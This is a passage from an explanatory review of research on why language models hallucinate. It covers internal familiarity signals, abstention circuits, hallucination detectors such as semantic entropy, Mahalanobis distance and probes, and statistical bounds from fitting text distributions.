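These models learned the surname patterns in pretraining, so the effect isn't confined to fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that hallucinations appear in pretraining at the same time as a model begins to learn facts about individuals. That timing is consistent with a shared mechanism, but also with a model simply becoming more confident about everyone at once.

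The fine-tuning experiments differ from ordinary pretraining in ways that could exaggerate the effect. Huang and colleagues showed their models the same few sentences for 100 rounds, with no counterexamples, while pretraining mixes each fact with a vast number of others. Kaplan and colleagues studied answers that a model had learned and then lost. DeepSeek-V3 may never have learned Adam Kalai's birthday, in which case there was no correct answer for facts about similar people to overwrite. To find out whether those facts supplied the false dates, researchers would have to vary which similar people appear in the pretraining data and check whether the invented birthdays change.

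## Does the model register that it does not know?

Interpolation can't fully explain hallucination if the network marks unfamiliar names. In that case, the model had a signal distinguishing the invented Tedoso Hall from a real landmark and still made up an answer.

The experiments with invented subjects did not show whether models abstained because they detected unfamiliar names or because the prompt made them abstain on nearly everything. Researchers have to examine the models' internal representations to tell which explanation is correct.

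### Directions that mark known and unknown names

Few of the numbers in a representation mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the whole vector $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active directions, so only a few are active for each vector. Many directions then correspond to something recognisable, such as a sentiment.

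Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for a marker of missing knowledge in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. For each direction, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. They then judged each direction by the entity type on which it did worst and chose those with the best results, so that they would not pick a marker that worked only for players.

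The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" direction is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, and also on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The last three closely resemble famous names, so the direction's activation evidently changes sharply enough here to separate similar names. The direction was also active more often on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

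They then tested whether the directions affect what a model does, using 100 questions about unknown entities. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of them. When the researchers added a large multiple of the "unknown" direction to its representations, it abstained on nearly all the questions for each of the four entity types. Adding the "known" direction made the model abstain slightly less often, and preventing it from writing anything in the "unknown" direction made it abstain much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

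Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, which had not been trained to abstain. Post-training apparently connected this existing signal to the model's replies.

The signal also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, while strengthening the "known" direction increased it. If the model still answers a question about an unknown entity, the answer probably depends more on the wording of the question than on the name.

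The model's reports about its own knowledge don't reliably reflect this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a stronger effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B. The method used a single direction, the difference between the model's average representations of well-known and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing the representations of 42 well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised the model's abstention rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing those of 84 obscure or invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies. Pushes of the same strength in random directions only garbled the text.

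Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes and applied it throughout the answer, so the experiment shows what the direction can do but doesn't establish that the model relies on it without intervention. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also found directions tied to invented facts about unknown entities and used them to change a model's behaviour.

Part of the signal may reflect odd spelling. Brzezinka found that a program given only the letters could often tell invented Polish names from real ones, though less well than a classifier given the model's representations.

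### Recognition can switch off a default refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognition of a name affects Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. In a chat, the model declines by default, because features that promote a reply such as "I apologize, but I cannot find..." become active for practically any question. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress these features, and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the known-entity features strongly enough, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

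The same error can occur without any intervention if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the features for known entities were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to name a paper.

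Interpolation would predict this wrong title, since the paper is by researchers close to Karpathy. The paper is also one of the best known in the field, so how often it appears in the training data could explain the choice equally well. The model's recognition of Karpathy's name explains why it gave a title at all.

This mechanism would also explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested invented more about obscure real works than about made-up ones. A real work may be just familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model has not learned the answer.

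The circuit describes only part of the model, because Anthropic notes that its method captures a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

### Known facts as attractor basins

Another proposed signal is the distance between a representation and the facts the model has stored. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) describes each learned fact as an attractor basin, a region in which the network's computation leads towards the same stored state, much as a Hopfield network settles on a stored pattern. In this account, an unknown entity has no basin of its own, so its representation drifts, but the output layer still produces a confident answer.

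They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,600 invented identifiers, such as E001050, each with a five-digit code. For each identifier $i$, they averaged the final-layer representations from several wordings of the question to get a centre $m_i$. The distance of a new question $x$ from the nearest centre is

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert,$$

where $h(x)$ is its representation just before the first digit of the answer. The average distance was 22 for identifiers from the training data and 133 for new ones, with no overlap between the two groups. The fine-tuned model invented a code for the new identifiers, although the original model had declined to give one.

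Liang and colleagues compared this distance with the entropy of the model's output, which is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one digit. About 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy, just like correct ones. An entropy threshold that caught every invented code would also reject 99.5% of the correct ones, while a distance threshold would reject none of them. The only steps between the two measurements are the final normalisation, the matrix that scores tokens, and softmax, so the signal must be lost there.

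However, the loss was small on average. AUROC, a common measure for comparing such signals, is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Entropy scored 0.98 and distance 1.00, so the advantage of distance came mostly from a minority of false answers that the model gave very confidently.

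On 196 real questions about capitals, languages and continents, without fine-tuning, distance again scored 1.00 and entropy only 0.62. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liang and colleagues calculated the centres from the 149 questions the model had answered correctly. Those questions were bound to lie near a centre, while the wrongly answered ones had no centre of their own. When the researchers used only centres from questions about capitals to judge answers about languages, the score fell to 0.17, far worse than chance. The experiment with codes has a similar weakness, because only the trained identifiers had centres. A fairer test would also calculate centres for new identifiers and check whether their representations cluster less tightly.

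#### Do the invented codes come from neighbours?

The experiment also comes close to testing the interpolation argument, because it compares false answers with the nearest stored item. The invented codes matched a stored identifier's code 17 to 21 times as often as they would by chance. But only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the nearest identifier. Liang and colleagues conclude that most matches come from a bias in the output layer towards codes it has learned to produce.

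That is evidence against simple copying from the nearest neighbour, but similarity still had some influence. Picking one of the 1,600 stored identifiers at random would have hit the nearest about 0.06% of the time. Some new identifiers also moved towards a stored one with a similar spelling, as E002050 did towards E001050. Questions that start in no basin can still end up in one. In a separate sample of 60 new identifiers, 31 ended up in a stored identifier's basin while the model wrote the code, and 29 did not settle in any.

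#### Confident errors in larger models

On ordinary trivia questions, larger models made fewer errors but were more often confident when they were wrong. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 82% of the questions wrong, and 0.3% of those errors had an entropy below 0.1. The 14-billion-parameter version got 32% wrong, but 21% of its errors had an entropy that low.

The explanation is the gap between the two highest token scores. Entropy falls below 0.1 once the gap exceeds about 5. If the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean $g$, the share of errors above that threshold is

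$$C \approx e^{-5/g}.$$

The mean gap was 0.86 in the small model and 3.01 in the large one. These gaps give values of 0.3% and 19%, close to those measured. Both models are now old, and the calculation doesn't explain why an individual answer is wrong. A confident error could come from a missing fact or from a real but misleading association.

### False answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that errors caused by misleading associations leave almost no internal trace. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, since Obama lived there for years. But it has little information to use when it completes the same sentence about the obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland".

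To separate such cases, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences and then blocked attention to the subject's name. They called a false answer an associated hallucination if blocking changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated one if it changed them less. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

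Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers inside the network. In both groups, the subject's representation was about equally strong, and a lot of information flowed from it to the position where the answer appeared. By layer 25, the representations at that position differed widely within each group, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The average similarity among unassociated hallucinations was still about 0.5, because the shared wording of the question dominated their representations.

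The heavy flow of information from the subject is partly a result of the labeling, which depends on blocking that flow. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that altering the subject's representation or the one at the answer position also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations. Even if both groups rely on the subject by definition, the network could still have carried a separate signal of whether an answer was true.

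Tests found little sign that the model registers when it does not know. They compared five ways to tell false answers from correct ones, three based on internal states and the others on the answer's probability and the subject's popularity. In Llama, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations but only between 0.48 and 0.69 for associated ones, which limits detectors built on these signals.

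Training models to abstain had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It declined about as many, 29.5%, of the new questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined just 33% of new questions that had produced associated hallucinations.

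Associated hallucinations are also more common for popular subjects, where users might least expect them. For the most popular subjects, they made up 14% of all completions and nearly three in ten false answers. For the least popular, they made up about 1% of all completions.

### Familiar names and missing facts

The findings are compatible because the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found track whether a model knows things about an entity, not whether a particular answer is true. Llama can know a great deal about Obama and still associate him with the wrong city. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded entities about which the model knew only a little, which excluded many of the cases where a model is most likely to recognize an entity without knowing the answer.

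Tedoso Hall is the easiest case for an internal warning, because the model has learned neither the name nor an answer. With Obama and Chicago, the name is familiar and a strong association supplies the wrong answer. Adam Kalai's birthday probably falls between the two. DeepSeek-V3 may well have learned the name of this published computer scientist, which would favour answering, but not his date of birth. It gave three different dates, which suggests that no single association dominated.

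Interpolation is less likely to explain an unassociated hallucination than an associated one. In an unassociated hallucination, the subject's name has little influence on the answer, which is more likely to reflect what usually follows such a question than facts about the subject's nearest neighbours. In an associated hallucination, the answer depends heavily on the name, but the false fact may still come from the subject's own associations rather than from a similar entity.

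### From a candidate answer to a reply

Even if interpolation does supply an answer, that answer is only a candidate, and abstention competes with it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure the competition just before the model writes its first token:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{\text{answer tokens}} z \; - \max_{\text{abstention tokens}} z.$$

Abstention tokens are those that begin replies such as "Unsure", and all others count as answer tokens. If $\Delta$ is positive, the leading answer token is more probable than the leading abstention token. For one unanswerable question put to Qwen 3.5 4B, $\Delta$ was 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable.

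Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models registered some difference, but they still favoured answering an average of 27% of those questions. Components that favour answering tended to act earlier in the network, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier components' effect.

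Strengthening the abstention components reduced unsupported answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but it raised unnecessary abstention on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. The balance between answering and abstaining can therefore shift without the model learning anything new.

This order differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition overrides it. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used questions that nobody can answer or whose answer was missing from a supplied text, so an unfamiliar name was rarely the reason a model couldn't answer.

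A model can also have an internal signal of what it knows without ever using it to abstain. Brzezinka tested one large model from each of four families, and the internal states of all four distinguished real Polish names from invented ones. Yet Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never abstained in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 52 to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes Gemma's behavior to a policy of caution about biographies on top of the knowledge signal.

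*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a similar separation in a model of classical Chinese. The model's internal signals could have supported expressions of uncertainty, and its training text contained such expressions, but it never used them to signal its own uncertainty. These results count against the claim that transformers can't represent ignorance. Some transformers lack a learned connection between the internal signal of ignorance and the reply.

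In the simple similarity predictor, "I don't know" had a fixed score and was chosen when all the neighbours were far away. In a real assistant, recognising a name can change that score, and post-training helps determine by how much. Two models could therefore both have "United States" as their candidate answer for Tedoso Hall, but one could give that answer while the other abstains.

Suppressing abstention exposes the model's candidate answer, but doesn't reveal where it came from. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a plain sentence outside the chat format, it said that Michael Batkin plays pickleball. When researchers activated its "known answer" features, it said he plays chess. Both answers are plausible, and neither indicates that the sport came from a particular person the model had learned about.

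## Can a false answer be recognised by its position in representation space?

If false answers come from regions where the training data are sparse, a question's distance from those data should help predict whether the answer will be false. Many hallucination detectors rely on positions in representation space, so their results are a test of the interpolation argument.

Position in representation space is an imperfect test of whether an answer is false. Interpolation often gives the right answer far from the training data, as when a model says that an unfamiliar computer scientist publishes in English, so a test based on distance should raise some false alarms. Even if the test worked, it wouldn't show that interpolation causes the errors, since rival explanations also predict more errors where data are sparse. The choice of distance also matters, since few detectors compare the question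 with the training data.

### Distance from a set of examples

The best-known distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. One runs the model on a set of reference examples and records a vector for each. The score for a new vector $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ describes how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 and no correlation. An answer 2 units from the centre in the wide direction scores 1. An answer 2 units away in the narrow direction scores 4, so it looks much more suspicious.

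*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including this one, on three older models (two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral). One task tested whether answers kept to a supplied text. The other three, from HalluLens, covered short factual questions, long answers about Wikipedia topics and questions about invented entities. The table gives the average AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

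| Score | Supplied text | Short facts | Long answers | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

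Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance on short facts and worse than chance on the other tasks, where bad answers tended to be closer to the centre than good ones. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as the true ones. This result is compatible with interpolation, since an answer blended from learned material should also look typical.

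Answer length may explain part of the result on supplied texts. For the larger Llama model, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The Mahalanobis score uses the average of an answer's token vectors, which varies less when there are more tokens. Long answers may therefore land near the centre whether or not they are true.

Mahalanobis distance is also a poor measure of sparseness, because it is measured from a single centre, while the interpolation argument is about gaps between clusters. In the earlier example, the training points at 1, 2 and 9 have an average of 4. A new point at 5, in the gap between 2 and 9, is closer to that centre than any of the training points, so it would be rated the least suspicious of the four.

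Agnimo and colleagues fitted the centre on 1,000 reference examples from each task, not on the model's training data. Pretraining data are extremely large and usually unpublished, as Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that distances based on whole answers were close to useless on nearly all of their eleven datasets. They got much better results by measuring the distance of each token separately, from a centre fitted only to answers they knew to be correct. On two of the datasets, using only correct answers raised their main measure by 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 means discarding answers at random and 1 means always discarding the worst first. But a score fitted this way measures how much an answer differs from correct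 answers, not how far the question is from the training data.

Some evidence supports distance-like scores. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each choice of token as a classification and adapt methods that flag unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. They report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks without training the detector. However, a model can reason incorrectly even when it has all the facts, so this result doesn't show that missing facts lie in sparse regions.

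### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

The method samples several answers and uses a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and calculates

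$$H = -\sum_m P(C_m)\,\log P(C_m),$$

where $P(C_m)$ is the share of group $m$. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai form three groups. If they were equally probable, the entropy would be about 1.10. If 3 July had 80% of the probability and 15 June the rest, it would be 0.50. A model that answered 3 July every time would score zero, and the detector would miss the error.

Later versions change how they compare the answers. Semantic density uses degrees of similarity instead of strict groups. EigenScore compares the model's internal vectors for the last token of each answer, and is high when these vectors spread in many directions. All of these methods are slow because they need repeated answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that several such methods, including semantic entropy, added between 315% and 700% to the running time with five samples per question, while their own distance-based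 methods added 5 to 8%.

Measuring disagreement between sampled answers works best on short factual questions. On tasks based on a supplied text, semantic entropy, semantic density and EigenScore were all worse than chance. That may be because two good summaries of a long document can include different details, so neither implies the other. Even on short factual questions, the probability of a single answer did about as well as semantic entropy. The ranking of the 46 scores hardly carried over between tasks, with an average rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 when the model was held fixed.

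Disagreement between a model's answers is also little help in finding where a false answer came from. The birthdays the model invented for Kalai could differ because it drew on the birthdays of several similar people or on dates that are common in text, and semantic entropy would be high in either case.

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a method that needs only one answer. It measures the statistical dependence between the model's vectors for key words in the question and in the answer, and treats weak dependence as a sign of hallucination. Averaged over six models and four sets of questions, its AUROC was about 3% higher in relative terms than that of the best method using repeated answers, and it took about half the computing time. The method suits false answers that depend little on the subject's name, but it should be less useful when a familiar name leads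 the model to the wrong associated fact.

### True and false answers to the same question

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) examined where repeated answers to the same question lie in representation space. They asked ten base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, about 100 recurring events in 2020 and in 2022. Each model answered each of the 200 questions 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as true or false, and its labels matched human labels in 87.9% of a sample of 1,000. A separate, much smaller network then turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers.

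True answers to the same question tended to cluster more tightly than false ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Ricco and colleagues measured the overlap with the ratio

$$R = \frac{2\,D_{\text{true–false}}}{D_{\text{true–true}} + D_{\text{false–false}}},$$

where each $D$ is a typical distance between two answers of the kinds named. A ratio of 1 means that a true answer is no further from a false one than answers of the same kind are from each other. The average was 1.13.

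They then looked for the single direction that best separates the groups, known as the Fisher direction:

$$v \propto (S_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the two group averages, $S_W$ measures the spread within the groups, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The formula favours directions in which the averages differ and the answers within each group vary little. If the averages differ equally in two numbers but one has 16 times the within-group variance, that number gets a sixteenth of the other's weight (ignoring $\lambda$). Along the Fisher direction, the average ratio rose to 7.26.

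Much of that rise is expected, because the calculation uses the labels to find the direction. With at most 150 answers and 384 numbers for each, some direction would usually separate the groups even if the labels were random.

A more convincing test uses answers that were not used to choose the direction. Ricco and colleagues fitted the direction on two thirds of the answers to a question and used it to classify the rest. Accuracy averaged 87.2%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant items found, averaged 90.7%, though it was below 90% for four of the ten models. Performance levelled off after about 30 to 60 labelled answers.

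The classifier's labels have to come from the same model and the same question as the answers it sorts. If the question is who won a particular race, the labels show which name is right, and the classifier can identify answers that resemble it. This method can sort thousands of answers to one question with little effort, but it can't check an answer to a new question. Ricco and colleagues leave open whether the directions agree across questions.

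The experiment measures the positions of answers, not how far the questions were from the training data, and the vectors don't come from the model that gave the answers. Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve knowledge that the model has. But they kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, which excludes most cases of missing knowledge. Their results show that a model can hallucinate when it has the relevant knowledge, but not how many hallucinations are of this kind.

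### Probes that learn from labelled examples

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vector. The simplest kind calculates

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the vector $(0.9, 0.3)$ gives a probability of 73%, and $(0.1, 0.6)$ gives 29%. Other probes use a small neural network instead, as does SAPLMA, a 2023 method that the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

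In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to spot statements that a given text does not support. A model reads the text and its continuation, which another model may have written, and the probe uses the reading model's vector at the final full stop. With Gemma 2 9B reading, the probe's F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. A probe trained on one set also worked well on the other, while a method based on shared words fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

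The probe did less well on stories containing a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. F1 was 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.84 with a larger one. O'Neill and colleagues prompted language models to write the false sentences, so the high scores on news may partly reflect their style.

O'Neill and colleagues also added the probe's direction to a smaller Gemma model while it wrote summaries. A strong push towards "unsupported" raised the hallucination rate to 86% of summaries. A strong push the other way brought it to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then repeated themselves. The passages of unrelated text that the probe rated least like hallucinations were also full of repetition. The direction may therefore partly separate new material from repeated material. New material in a summary is often unsupported, but a correct answer from memory is also absent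 from the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues did not test the probe on false claims about the world, which the interpolation argument is mainly about.

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a harder test than transfer between two sets of news articles. They trained detectors on several kinds of task and tested them on one that they had left out. On science questions, SAPLMA's score fell from 0.39 when it was trained on the same task to 0.09 when it was not. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 0.48 to −0.10, slightly worse than discarding answers at random. A detector that combined distances with answer probability kept most of its performance and scored 0.64 on the science questions, but answer probability alone scored 0.58.

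*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every method it examined was close to random on unfamiliar data. It also reports that a spurious correlation in the data explains much of the leading method's success on RAGTruth, the supplied-text dataset that Agnimo and colleagues used. A probe that relies on such a correlation detects something that accompanies errors in one dataset but may have nothing to do with their cause.

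### Common misconceptions

A model may also repeat a falsehood that is common in its training text, such as a myth about cracking your knuckles. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose why detectors should struggle with such errors. In their theory, a model that hallucinates on an ordinary factual question falls back to a default internal state, close to the one it reaches after an uninformative prompt such as "Hello". Later layers pull it closer to that default, and the details of the question are lost. This is nearly the opposite of Liang and colleagues' account, in which learned facts have basins and unknown ones drift.

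In this theory, misconceptions have their own basins because the model learned them the same way it learned true facts. Their positions should therefore overlap with those of true answers. Repeated sampling shouldn't reveal them either if the model gives the same false answer each time. Interpolation isn't needed to explain these errors, since they don't come from a gap in the data.

The measurements don't fit the theory well. Cherukuri and Varshney describe detection on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as close to chance, but their table gives a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 for four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and 0.96 for two models with 7 and 8 billion. The two larger models did worse on one set of ordinary factual questions, where they scored only 0.55 while three of the four small models scored 0.98.

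Some of the best scores also look suspicious. On a set of questions that require several facts, one model's true and false answers were perfectly separable at its first layer. The model has done very little processing by then, so the two sets of texts probably differed in some superficial way. Detectors may still fail on misconceptions, as they did on the false answers that Cheang and colleagues traced to strong associations, but these results don't establish that they do.

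### Coverage of the training data

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the role of sparse data in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They used RedPajama, a family of models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public, and indexed nearly all of that text, omitting a small share of books for copyright reasons. For each question, they counted how often short sequences of its tokens appeared in the index. For example, a question about the Communist Manifesto includes the sequence "for the Communist".

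Models were less likely to hallucinate when a question's wording was more common, but the link was weak. AUROC was about 0.6 on general factual questions, and there was no measurable link when the answer was in a supplied passage. The model's own confidence in its answer was a better guide. Adding wording frequency to confidence raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions, and by more on another set where confidence alone worked poorly.

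Interpolation predicts the direction of the effect, but so do limited memory and simple frequency. The effect's weakness is not strong evidence against any of them, because word counts do not measure distance between representations. A question about an obscure person can consist almost entirely of common phrases, while an odd phrasing of a famous fact can have a low count and still get a representation close to those of many familiar questions.

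The detectors with the highest scores tell us the least about what causes false answers. Ricco and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues gave their classifiers labelled true and false answers, so the classifiers could succeed regardless of what caused the errors. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented place names, in which they measured similarity before training, remains better evidence for interpolation. No detector described here measures how far a question is from the model's actual pretraining examples in the model's own representation space.

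## Does fitting a distribution force errors in any architecture?

Kalai and Vempala present the main rival to the interpolation argument. They derive hallucination from every base model's task of estimating the distribution of text from a finite sample, without using representations. Their result holds for any learning algorithm, not just neural networks.

One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often post sentences like this, so a good predictor of text has to assign them some probability. But when a model generates such sentences by itself, they will nearly always be false.

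### Estimating what the training data missed

How often a model has to invent such facts depends on how many true facts are missing from its training data. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their number, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a collection of texts contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of three other people's. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 30% chance that the remaining nine don't include that person, because three of the ten are single mentions. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 30% of future birthday mentions will likewise be about someone new. This share of mentions, rather than of people, is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate.

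The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it gives the same probability occur in real text with that frequency on average, though individual statements may not. If one statement in a million gives the birthday of a person missing from the training data, a calibrated model can divide that one-in-a-million probability equally among the 365 possible dates. The total probability is correct, but 364 out of every 365 birthdays the model generates for that person are false.

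If real text devotes 30% of its birthday statements to people the sample missed, a calibrated model has to give such statements about 30% of its probability, and nearly all of that goes to false dates. Kalai and Vempala prove that

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ \ge\ \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

The hallucination rate here is the probability that the model produces a false statement when given no prompt. The analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes regularity, meaning that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

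The regularity assumption rules out interpolation, because under it similar cases carry no information a model could use. Kalai and Vempala note that real life is less arbitrary. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and might hallucinate less.

Kalai and Vempala's bound also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations, such as invented references. Researchers list their papers on websites and in indexes, so most references should occur several times in the training data, and the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited memory as one possible cause.

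### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and abstentions using a problem they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a prompt and a response, such as a person and a date, and labels the response valid or false. Half of the test cases come from the training distribution, which again contains no errors, and the other half are false responses chosen uniformly at random.

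Any language model can serve as this classifier. One looks up the probability that the model gives to the response and labels it valid if that exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false responses. A birthday has 364 false dates, so the threshold is about 0.27%. A model that generates only true dates must give them high probabilities and false dates almost none, which would also make it a good classifier. Conversely, if no classifier can tell the true dates from the false ones, the model can't avoid generating false ones. Theorem 1 makes this exact:

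$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

The left side is the share of prompts, drawn from the training distribution, to which the base model gives a false response. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model gets wrong when used as a classifier. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false responses to any prompt. For birthdays it is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because both the true date and an abstention are valid.

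The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of responses that the model rates above the threshold. Then $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, the gap between the set's probability under the model and its probability under the training distribution.

Three simple models show how the terms interact. Each has to give a birthday that was not in its training data, and in the training distribution the answer to such a question is always the true date.

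| Model | Is-It-Valid error | $\delta$ | Lower bound from Theorem 1 | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | ≈50% | 1 | below zero | 100% |
| Always abstains | 50% | 1 | below zero | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the calibrated model. The other two models are equally miscalibrated, but one is always wrong and the other is never wrong. Miscalibration therefore allows a model to avoid errors but does not guarantee that it will.

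### Why training keeps $\delta$ small

The abstaining model shows that a model can avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models still hallucinate because they are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the responses above the threshold have 90% of the model's probability but only 80% of the training distribution's. Multiply the model's probabilities for these responses by a number $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is one again. The loss changes by

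$$-0.8 \ln s + \ln(0.9\,s + 0.1).$$

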